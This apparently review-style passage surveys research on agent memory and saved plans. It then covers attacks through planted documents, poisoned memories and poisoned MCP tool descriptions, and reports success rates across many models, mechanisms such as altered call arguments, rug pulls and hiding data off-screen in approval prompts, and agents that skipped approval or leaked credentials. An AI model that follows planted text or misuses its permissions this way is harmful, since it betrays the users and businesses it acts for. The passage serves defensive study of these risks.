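Wang, Mao and colleagues compared advice alone with advice plus such functions. With the functions, GPT-4 got slightly more individual steps right (46.4% against 45.1%) but completed fewer whole tasks (3.6% against 4.8%). It called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. The main weakness of automatic execution is that a function can't respond to what appears on the page while it runs. One failure involved a flight-booking site, which may offer a list of nearby airports when a user types "New York". The function couldn't choose from that list.

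When a refund plan is saved as advice, the model can detect a new policy before it issues a refund, though it might not. Saving the plan as a function removes that chance, but the shop can build in a check that the model can't skip.

### What agents gain from saved plans

With Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which span five websites. An existing agent, BrowserGym, completed 23.5% with more information about each page. With the same page information as the workflow agent, BrowserGym completed 15.0% and took 7.9 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for the workflow agent. Many WebArena tasks are variants of one another, so a further test used one task from each group of variants. Saved workflows raised success on this test from 20.5% to 33.2%, which shows that the benefit wasn't limited to near-copies of earlier tasks. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023,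 so these success rates are only of historical interest.

Other systems use saved plans mainly to cut costs. In *Agentic Plan Caching* by Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), a small model reduces each request to a keyword such as "mean calculation". If the store holds a plan under exactly that keyword, a small model adapts it to the request. Otherwise a large, expensive model writes a new plan. If the agent gets the right answer with the new plan, the software removes names and numbers from the plan and saves it. Compared with always using the large model, this halved the cost on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy. On a set of financial questions, it also cut the running time by 27%.

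The savings depend on how readily the software treats an old plan as a match. Zhang and colleagues varied this on the financial questions:

| Setting | Tasks that reused a plan | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for only one stored plan | 2% | $3.97 | 92% |
| Identical keywords | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keywords over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83% |
| Keywords over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77% |

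Between the last two rows, reuse rises by ten percentage points and accuracy falls by six, so many of the additional matches were probably poor. The plans may not have caused the whole decline in the table, because each reuse also replaces the large planning model with a small one.

Reusing a plan is safer than reusing an answer. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a store of answers indexed only by the request can't detect when an answer is out of date. If a customer asks how many headphones are in stock, a saved plan at least makes the agent look up the number again.

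*AgenticCache* (2026) lets agents in simulated physical environments act on saved plan steps immediately, while a language model checks and corrects the saved steps in the background. Success rose by 22% on average, delays fell by 65% and token use halved. This approach suits movements that an agent can correct a moment later. It is less suited to actions such as refunds, because the money may already have left the shop's account by the time the background check finds a problem.

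Saved procedures can also become too specialised. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested written procedures, called skills, on 382 workplace tasks. When a language model revised the skills once after reading records of their use, success rose by 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points. One skill covered handling PDF files, which project managers mostly summarise for executives and data scientists extract data from. When the skill came from runs in the same role, it improved results by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 points for data scientists. When the researchers swapped the two roles' versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

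### How stored mistakes spread

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience following. It helps when the stored run was correct, but an agent that copies a wrong run and saves the result adds another error to the memory it will draw on later.

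They tested three agents, which answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path and classified network attacks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored runs and then followed one of four storage rules:

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
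| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents performed worse when they added every run to memory than when they added none. To check whether wrong outputs were responsible, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved, and the improvement grew over time for agents that had stored every run or only those a language model approved. This is good evidence that stored errors build up.

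In a newer study, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Despite the title, memory helped on average. Across the nine combinations of model and task set, agents completed about 41% of tasks without memory, 49% when they stored lessons and similar summaries, 53.5% when they stored raw runs, and 49% when they stored both. In one case, Llama 4 Scout on the science tasks, storing both led to slightly worse results than having no memory.

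The summaries can bring back errors that someone has deleted. Suppose an agent stores a faulty rule and follows it in ten runs. Deleting the rule leaves the ten runs in memory, and a model that later summarizes them may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found statistical links between earlier and later faulty rules, which fit this explanation but don't prove it.

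Storing raw runs may not always be better. In the plan-caching study, a small model scored 72% with full records and 85.5% with short templates, because it struggled with the long records. On WebArena, workflows that kept whole action sequences did as well as ones that a model had broken down into general routines. The best form probably depends on how well the model handles long inputs.

An unsuitable plan doesn't always mislead a model. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model a saved shopping procedure that picks the cheapest item in each category and adds up the prices. The new tasks changed the quantities or offered a discount on a particular pair of items. In 24 runs with a saved procedure and eight without, the model made none of the mistakes Cao had predicted. It found the discounted pair for $7, although the saved procedure would have led to a pair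 costing $8.

Every task stated all the relevant facts, and 32 runs are too few to rule out a moderate error rate. In an earlier pilot, the model chose a $36.80 basket with two versions of the procedure and the correct $20 basket without one, though follow-up tests found no recurring pattern. The result still suggests that the shop's agent should retrieve the current policy even when it has a saved plan, although this means doing some of the searches the plan was meant to avoid.

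### MemEvoBench

The studies discussed so far measure whether an agent completes its task. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent behaves safely when its memory contains flawed experience. In 108 of its cases, the agent answers questions on subjects such as health and finance with misleading notes in its memory. The other 83 cases concern workflows.

The researchers built the workflow cases from 20 common environments in a larger safety benchmark, such as email and online shopping, and reused its requests, tools and risk categories. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote both correct and misleading workflow memories. A misleading memory looks like a routine success but contains an unsafe step, such as sharing a document without verification. During the test, tool results may include misleading instructions or private details the agent didn't ask for. Two people reviewed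 every case.

Each case has three rounds with related requests, and the software adds the agent's response to memory after each round. In a second version, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and criticises safe behaviour that costs time or effort. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses in the workflow cases. In the last column, the agent had a tool for correcting its memories and received no biased feedback:

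| Model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 3, biased feedback | Round 3, correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 69% | 87% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 83% | 88% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 84% | 86% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 83% | 90% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 84% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 89% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 82% | 92% | 92% | 87% |
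| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 85% | 90% | 94% | 90% |

The benchmark's control test suggests that the requests and tool results are enough to cause most of these failures, even without the misleading workflows. Without any memory, Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 78% of the first-round workflow cases and 89% of the third-round ones, almost exactly as with memory. Qwen3-Next-80B also did about as badly without memory. The later requests may simply be harder, which would explain the higher rate in the third round. Memory did make a large difference in the question cases, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round unsafe rate was 27% without memory and 67% with it.

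The effect of biased feedback is easier to interpret, because the agents received the same requests with and without it. Biased feedback raised GPT-5's unsafe rate in the third round from 69% to 87%. An agent that learns from customer ratings could face similar pressure, since customers tend to like fast refunds.

Safety instructions in the prompt lowered the average unsafe rate in the third round by only about one percentage point. The correction tool lowered it by about nine points, but its effect depended on the memory system. When Xie and colleagues used A-MEM, a more structured memory, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate in the first round was 60% without the tool and 74% with it.

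### How an unsafe refund plan builds a good record

Suppose that last month the shop began to require an employee's approval for refunds above $100. The agent's August plan has no approval step. The software ranks plans by

score = (successes + 1) / (runs + 2)

which keeps a plan with a single lucky run from ranking first. Before the change, the plan had succeeded in all eight of its runs, for a score of 9/10, or 0.90. Since then the agent has used it for 20 more refunds, five of them above $100. All the payments went through, so the software counted 20 more successes and the score rose to 29/30, or 0.97.

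A newer plan includes the approval step. In ten runs, employees reject three refunds, and the software counts the rejections as failures. The newer plan scores 8/12, or 0.67, and the agent keeps using the old one.

The ranking changes if the software counts the five unapproved payments as failures and the three refusals as correct results. The old plan then scores 0.80 and the new one 0.92. But if only one of the 20 refunds had been above $100, the old plan would have scored 0.93 and still ranked first. Rare violations barely change an average score, so a single unapproved payment should be enough to suspend the plan.

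### Verifying, expiring and deleting plans

Storing only verified successes gave the best results in Xiong and colleagues' comparison of storage rules. However, their strictest rule used correct answers known in advance, which a working agent rarely has. The shop could instead compare each run with its order records and approval log. Storing only successes also discards useful experience. The system in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) learns from failures and recoveries as well, and records which run each lesson came from. If the shop later found that a run had broken a rule, it could use those records to find every lesson drawn from that run.

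A saved plan can also include a list of the conditions it depends on. *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "skill drift" for a saved skill that silently becomes wrong as its environment changes, and describes a method that checks the skill's recorded assumptions against current conditions. For the refund plan, the software could save the policy version and the definition of `issue_refund`, and have the agent make a new plan if either had changed. A list of individual conditions would probably have missed the approval rule, because in August nobody had reason to write down that approval was unnecessary. Comparing versions catches any change to the policy, but it also discards good plans after harmless edits.

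*Learning to Remember* (2026) argues that saved procedures also need versions, retirement and rollback. Rollback helps when a revision makes a plan worse, but it wouldn't help with the refund plan because every earlier version also lacks the approval step.

Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had seldom retrieved in a recent period. This shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. But a shop's agent retrieves a popular refund plan every day, so this rule would never delete the plan, even if the refund policy changed. The shop should instead set each plan to expire a certain time after someone last checked it against current policy.

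Deletion by later outcome removes a record if the runs that used it turned out badly. Once the agent has retrieved a record more than n times, the software deletes it if

(1/f) Σ Φₘ ≤ β

where f is the number of retrievals, Φₘ is the score of the m-th run that used the record, and β is a threshold. When known answers supplied the scores, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model supplied them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model misjudged runs and deleted useful records. The rule also averages outcomes, so it would keep a refund plan that rarely breaks the approval rule.

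Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose storing only raw runs and their outcomes. For each new task, a model can write fresh guidance from the relevant runs, which the software then discards. They compared this with an agent that saved its guidance for later tasks. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks with fresh guidance and 26.7% with saved guidance. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Discarding guidance would not fix the refund plan, because all 28 of its stored runs lack an approval step and fresh guidance based on them would probably lack one too.

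### Why task success is a weak test of safety

Most of these experiments score only the final result, so an agent that opens another customer's file on the way to a correct answer gets the same score as one that doesn't. Even the strictest storage rule would save the first agent's run as a good example. *Learning to Remember* also warns that an agent may succeed through a shortcut that works only in one benchmark and then save it as a general skill.

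A run of successes is also poor evidence about rare harm. Suppose a plan skips a check that matters in one refund out of 200. The chance that 20 independent refunds all go well is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. It would take roughly 600 refunds for the chance of at least one failure to reach 95%, and the shop would notice that failure only if it was looking for it.

Some unsafe actions happen because the agent is completing its task. In MemEvoBench, agents followed stored workflows to the end even when that meant sharing passwords or forwarding financial details. A better test for a saved plan therefore includes cases in which the agent should stop. The shop could run the August plan in a test copy of its system, using a $120 refund that nobody has approved, and reject the plan if the agent pays. *Always-On Agents* reports that probing stored skills under realistic conditions catches failures that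 reading their text misses, because a skill that looks harmless can become unsafe when combined with particular data in the agent's memory.

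## Experiments with planted documents, memories and tool descriptions

In most of the experiments so far, agents made mistakes without anyone trying to cause them. An attacker who can put text into one of the agent's stores can try to cause them on purpose. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions for a stranger's ends. To test this, researchers plant an item, give the agent ordinary tasks and count how often it does what the attacker wanted. The three stores give attackers different openings:

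| Store | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | How long the effect can last | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anyone whose text ends up in the index, such as a supplier, a customer or the author of a web page | When a search returns the passage | Until someone removes the document and rebuilds the index | What users are likely to ask |
| Memory and saved plans | The agent, which may save parts of anything it reads | At the start of a session, or when a memory search returns the entry | Until someone deletes the entry and every copy of it | Roughly what the agent saves and what later tasks will be about |
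| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher, or anyone who takes over its server | Whenever the software shows the tool to the model | As long as the server stays connected | Which other tools the agent probably has |

Anyone who can get an agent to read a document can indirectly influence its memory, even though only the agent writes to it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole chat channel, so any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence the answers that colleagues receive. The paper's own attack succeeded in 95% of attempts at best, and this result was not typical.

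### Planted documents

A planted document affects an agent only if a search returns it and the model then uses its claims or follows its instructions. For example, if a false refund policy appears in the results for half of all refund questions and changes the model's answer in a quarter of those cases, it affects one refund question in eight.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early attack of this kind. According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, it belongs to a line of work which showed that a few documents optimised for the purpose can take control of a model's answers. That work used fixed document collections, and its results give little indication of how often a current agent would take a wrong action.

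A false fact may be harder to catch than a command because it looks like everything else in the index. Someone who plants a false refund policy can also give it a recent date, and the larger models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests relied much more on a wrong note when it had a later date.

More recently, researchers have measured how often agents obey a planted command after reading it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to one tool result that the agent read during an ordinary task. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the instruction in the same session in 21% to 25% of runs, depending on its memory system.

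The software around the model can greatly affect whether a planted command works. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a planted command from an older benchmark on agents with five memory designs. It failed almost every time with three designs and worked in 1% to 22% of cases with a fourth. With the fifth, ExpeL, it worked in 92% of cases. ExpeL stores records of past tasks as examples to follow, and the agent followed the planted command too.

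In both experiments the researchers made sure that the agent read the planted text, so these figures don't measure how often a search would have retrieved it from a company's index.

### Four ways into memory

A command in a document normally stops working when the session ends. If the agent saves it, the command can return in later sessions, when nobody is looking at the document any more. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

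- The planted text asks the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The developers have told the agent to save anything useful, and the model judges that the planted text qualifies.
- The conversation gets too long or the session ends, and a model summarises it, planted text included.
- The agent turns a finished task into a saved procedure that contains a step from the planted text.

Only the first requires text that looks like a command. The shop's agent summarises every session, so a false statement in a customer's letter could reach its memory even if the letter contains no request to store it.

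For an attack through memory to succeed, the agent must write the planted text, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The overall rate is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Published attack rates often refer to only one of these three factors, which makes them easy to misread.

### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant. The attacker can't see the assistant's memory and takes no part in later sessions. The attacker uses the document to try to make the assistant store a false statement about the user, which has no effect until a later task makes it relevant.

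The researchers paired documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories to plant. They tested 700 pairs. In 500 of them the attacker wanted to change what the assistant said or recommended, and in the other 200 the attacker wanted it to act differently with its tools. For the later sessions, the researchers put successfully planted memories among harmless ones, removed the original document and gave the assistant a new task. The table covers the goals that involve tools, when the model itself decides what to save:

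| Model | Memory written | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

In the study, GPT-5.5 wrote planted memories 99.8% of the time when the goal was to change its conversation. Those memories were retrieved in 92% of related conversations and changed the reply in 54% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%, which is still high but half the rate for writing alone.

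When the researchers counted complete chains, attacks on conversation succeeded in 41% to 74% of related sessions, depending on the model, and attacks on tool use in 3% to 66%. The 3% is almost certainly Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, because no other model wrote so few of these memories. In unrelated sessions, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store a planted memory than at ignoring one already in the store, so it would be less well protected against a planted memory that another program had stored.

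These rates depend on both the model and its software. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, but less when they copied the style of Claude's or Gemini's. When a separate program managed the memory, GPT-5.5's writing rate for tool-related goals fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

The results also depend on the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model propose planted texts and another criticise the failures, and repeated this until the texts worked well. They compared these texts with an older attack that hides the goal in an invented user review. On GPT-5.5, the older attack succeeded in 4.2% of the conversation cases and the improved text in 99.8%, so a developer who tested only the older attack would have greatly underestimated the risk.

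The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22, which confirms that the attack works outside the laboratory. But the researchers picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so these aren't the usual success rates.

### Two agents with the same model

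Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, on a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent handles a task that includes planted text, the researchers inspect its memory, and the agent then receives a related request in a new session.

The paper's "attack success rate" counts only how often the agent stored the planted instruction. A second rate counts how often a stored instruction changed the agent's later behaviour. Because the second covers only cases that passed the first, multiplying them gives the share of all attempts that worked from start to finish:

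| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and later followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A request that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated so often that the summary includes it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
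| A false fact | 8% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27% |
| A false record of an earlier success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A task that leaves an extra step in a saved procedure | not supported | not supported | 58% | 36% |

Averaged over these methods, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes worked from start to finish. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from their design. Hermes saves text to memory more readily, and it summarises its memory at a low limit of 2,200 characters. It also adds the stored memory to the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so planted text often stays in memory without reaching the model.

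Hermes saves more and recalls it automatically, which can make an agent more useful on long tasks. Dash and colleagues present the risk as a tradeoff for that usefulness. They tested only one model, and the numbers could differ with another. For email, chat and web pages, they gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as outside data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

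### One planted text over many sessions

Most tests stop after one later session, but Yang and colleagues followed a single planted text through runs of up to 60 tasks. They took the tasks from an existing benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and chat software, and defined one attack goal for each. The attacker did nothing more after planting the text, while the agent kept saving and retrieving memories as usual.

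Their first experiment used runs that stayed within one kind of software. In each pair below, the first number is for an ordinary planted text and the second for one that another model had improved for that memory system:

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
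| Memora (facts linked to full records) | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |
| Letta (a core memory plus an archive) | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |

Nearly every system stored the text, so storage explains little of the variation. Graphiti, for example, kept the planted text but returned only short facts about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the command.

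Even when a memory search returned an ordinary planted text, the agent acted on it in at most about a quarter of tasks. The improved texts raised this rate to 64% with Letta and 47% with A-MEM. Both systems had already retrieved the ordinary texts often, so most of their gain came from more persuasive wording.

Revising an attack can also make it less effective in the first session but more effective later, so testing only the first session can make the revision look like a failure. With Mem0, the improved text succeeded 10% of the time in the session where the agent first read it, compared with 21% for the earlier version, but it affected 21% of later tasks instead of 8%.

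The agent also wrote new memories based on the planted text. Of the searches that returned any planted material, 18% to 40% included these newer memories for ordinary texts and 37% to 63% for improved ones. Deleting the original entry would have left the newer memories in place, so the attack could return, much like the faulty rules in the experiments on saved plans.

A full memory offers some protection. In another experiment, the researchers first loaded about 48 harmless conversations into each memory. Planted texts then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta, because they had to compete with many other entries. The 5.3% rate was for Memora, whose runs averaged about 21 later tasks each, so 45% of its runs still had at least one affected task. The share of runs affected matters more than the share of tasks for an agent that pays refunds.

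### Harm that no single entry reveals

The planted memories described so far mostly contain the whole attack in one entry. Another paper titled *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tested attacks that split a false claim across several entries. Each entry looks harmless, and the model draws the false conclusion only when it reads them together. A third type is a single entry that has no effect until a particular situation comes up, such as the monthly report.

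The test covered 1,227 cases on ten models without any defence. On average, the answer matched the attacker's aim in 45% of cases with a single entry, 52% with a claim split across entries and 77% with an entry designed to take effect only in a particular situation. The test always supplied that situation, so the 77% doesn't account for how often it would arise in practice.

GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer most often, in 67% of all cases, and GPT-4o least often, in 55%, so the newer model was no safer. Without planted memories, the models answered 94% of the same requests correctly. Gao and colleagues also removed the planted entries from the input and asked again, which corrected about 96% of the wrong answers in the single-entry cases, 89% in the split cases and 92% in the others. Nothing else in the input had changed, so this is strong evidence that the planted memories caused those wrong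 answers.

Entries that came from a tool result or another agent did more damage than those that came from the user. Memory systems that kept the original text whole were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were the least. Mem0, which also extracts facts, stored fewer planted texts than the other systems in MemoryDojo. Extracting facts therefore seems to help somewhat, probably because it drops part of the attack.

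### Tools that do harm without a call

A tool with a poisoned description can do harm even if the model never calls it. The model reads every description on its list before it chooses a tool, and a description can contain a rule about another tool. Suppose the shop adds the courier's server for parcel tracking, and the tracking tool's description includes a false rule about refunds. When the model handles a refund, it also reads that rule and may change how it calls the shop's own `issue_refund`. The logs then contain a call to a trusted tool with valid credentials, and no mention of the tracking tool.

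Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured this with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of more than 1,300 cases, they added one poisoned tool to the real ones from a server and gave the model a harmless request. The attack succeeded if the model then called a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. Three variants had different success rates:

- Changing an argument of a call that the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, worked in 46.7% of cases on average.
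- Presenting the poisoned tool as the one the user needed, and having the model call a different tool first, worked in 36.7%.
- Making the model add an unwanted call to an unrelated task worked in 26.7%.

The first variant is probably the most successful because the model still calls the tool the user expects. It is also the hardest for a person to notice. In the shop example, the agent would refund the right order but for the wrong amount.

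Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at about 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 59.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3%. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Its results for Alibaba's Qwen3 support this for reasoning but not clearly for size. Letting the model reason before answering raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes. With reasoning on, the rates were 42%, 27%, 59% and 51% from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend. Some low rates may also reflect limited ability rather than caution, because a model that struggles to follow a rule with several steps will also struggle to follow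 the attacker's.

In about 19% of the unsuccessful attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. *MCPTox* counts these attacks as failures because they were meant to stay hidden. A shop would be unlikely to agree, since its agent would have called an attacker's tool.

A planted text that works in one place can fail almost completely in another. Wang, Gao and colleagues moved commands that an older benchmark plants in tool results into tool descriptions. With the smallest Qwen3 model and reasoning on, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. They suggest that a command in a result is what the model has read most recently, whereas a description is one of many and has to state when its rule applies. A model that resists commands planted in search results may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions.

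All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so developers can't use the rates for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to predict how the models of late 2026 would do. The problem may not have gone away, because in the memory experiments GPT-5.5 and other models from 2026 still often followed planted text, though those attacks reached the models through a different store.

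### The program between the model and the tools

*MCPTox* tests models but not clients, the programs that fetch tools and may ask the user before running one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients with four kinds of tool poisoning. Every client except Google's Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences among the other six come mainly from the client.

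Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and the MCP standard doesn't require them to. Some clients asked the user for approval, but this gave limited protection. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every argument of a call, though the user had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. An attacker can put stolen information in the off-screen part, and people who approve dozens of calls a day soon stop scrolling.

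Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test hardly varied the model, so it can't establish this. *MCPTox* tested different models with the same software and found attack success rates between 5% and 73%. It is safer to assume that both matter, and a team should test the combination of client and model it plans to use.

Another benchmark, *MCPSecBench*, tests fewer clients but more types of attack. It tries 15 types on Claude Desktop, Cursor and ChatGPT. The wider range is useful because a client that handles poisoned descriptions well may still fail in other ways, for instance when it logs in to a server.

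### Winning the choice, and changing after approval

Some attackers want the agent to call their tool. Huang and colleagues mention an attack that uses the tool's description to manipulate the model's preferences. Its inventors tried it on several models in the client Cline. If the attack works, the attacker's tool receives whatever the model puts into the arguments, which might include a customer's name and address. The tool also returns a result, where the attacker can plant more text.

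In a large registry, tool retrieval must put such a tool on the short list, and the model must then pick it from there. A description that closely matches common requests could help with both steps. The experiments on similar tool names suggest that this risk is realistic, because a misleading match sometimes led both the search and the model to the wrong tool even without an attacker.

Tool retrieval could also limit the attacks in *MCPTox*, which puts the poisoned tool directly into the model's input. In a registry of thousands of tools, a parcel tracker might never be retrieved for a refund request, and then its false rule about refunds would have no effect. An attacker could get around this by describing the tool as useful for refunds, but that would make the description more suspicious to a human reader.

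A publisher can also show an accurate description when the user approves the tool and replace it later, which security researchers call a rug pull. As with the courier's server, nothing in the registry has to change, and the `ttlMs` field doesn't require anyone to compare the new description with the old one.

Approval at installation is therefore weak protection. According to Huang and colleagues, Cline and Claude's command-line client show users the tool descriptions during setup, but not in full when the tools run. A client could store the approved text and ask for approval again if any word changed. Without that check, the shop's approval in March still applies after the courier rewrites the description in April.

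These two attacks have a clear mechanism, but the evidence on how often they succeed is much thinner than for hidden rules in descriptions.

### From a document to a tool call

One planted item can pass through several stores. Suppose someone writes to the shop claiming that a regular supplier has a new email address. The agent reads the letter and saves the address as a contact detail. Three weeks later, when the letter is no longer open, an employee makes an ordinary request to send the supplier a confidential price list. The agent recalls the saved address and calls the email tool with it.

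Torres and colleagues tested chains of this kind. They gave agents emails and calendar entries from an invented working week, then planted one more message and later made a normal request. They ran 16 scenarios five times each, with five memory designs and four models. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages. Once retrieved, the planted memories changed the agents' behaviour in about 60% of cases on average.

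ExpeL had the lowest rates at this last step, between 28% and 63%, but it also obeyed a direct command 92% of the time. Treating memories as examples of past work seems to make an agent less likely to accept a false address as a fact. No memory design in this test was safest against both false addresses and direct commands.

Four of the studies followed a planted text from reading through to a later session in which the agent could act. They differ in how continuous the chain was:

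- Yang and colleagues let one run continue without interruption, so each stage depended on what had really happened before.
- Torres and colleagues did the same for a single later request, with a small number of scenarios.
- Dash and colleagues also used a single later request, but for several kinds of content skipped the tool call that would have fetched the text.
- Pulipaka and colleagues mainly tested the stages separately, with the same number of planted memories for every model, and reported complete chains in addition.

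Testing the stages separately shows where an attack fails. It also avoids a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored too few planted memories for a reliable estimate of what it does with them. But testing the complete chain gives a better estimate of how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

Two links in these chains need more testing. The first is whether a poisoned description could also make the agent save a note, which would remain after the shop had disconnected the server. *MCPTox* doesn't test this because it ends with the model's choice of a call. The second is the saved plan. Dash and colleagues describe how an agent that improves its own procedures may treat every run without an error as proof that a planted step belongs there, but their test has only one later session, too few to see this happen. The shop's unsafe refund plan built up a good record in the same way, though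 nobody had planted the bad step.

### From attack rates to harm

The results depend on which attack goals the researchers chose. Pulipaka and colleagues found that memories promoting a product were among the easiest to plant, while memories that make the agent send private data to an outsider were among the harder. An average success rate across goals therefore depends on how many of each kind the benchmark contains. Only a few goals matter to the shop, chiefly false refunds and leaked customer data, and it would learn more from fifty tests of those than from a thousand tests of mixed goals.

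The tools were mostly simulated too. A simulated email tool accepts any address, but a company's mail system may block messages to unknown domains. The shop's payment function may refuse a second refund for the same order. Such rules would stop some of the actions that the studies count as successes. But simulations can also understate the risk, because a real agent reads more outside text, has more tools and runs for months.

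Most of the attacks weren't designed to defeat a particular defence. *MCPTox* acknowledges this about its own cases, which follow general patterns. If a filter blocks a real attacker's text, the attacker can change it and try again. When Pulipaka and colleagues let their attack adapt to one defence, its success rate in planting memories on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6% to 65%. Success rates from a fixed set of attacks are therefore closer to a minimum for what a persistent attacker could achieve.

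The rates don't measure how often agents come to harm in use, because every test begins with an attack. Suppose the shop's agent reads 1,000 messages a day, one in 10,000 contains planted text, and 40% of those attacks work. The shop would then suffer one harmful action about every 25 days. If only one message in a million contained planted text, the shop would suffer one in almost seven years. The 40% comes from the experiments. The share of messages with planted text depends on who can write to the agent and what they stand to gain, and attackers can largely control that share if the shop has a public contact form.

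## Surveys of public tool registries

An agent can encounter a hostile tool only if somebody has published one and the agent's software connects to it. Attack experiments don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers plant the tool themselves. Surveys of public registries provide some of the missing evidence by collecting thousands of published tools and counting those that look malicious, carelessly made or abandoned. The reported shares range from zero to almost half, mainly because researchers count different things and divide by different totals.

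### From registry entries to percentages

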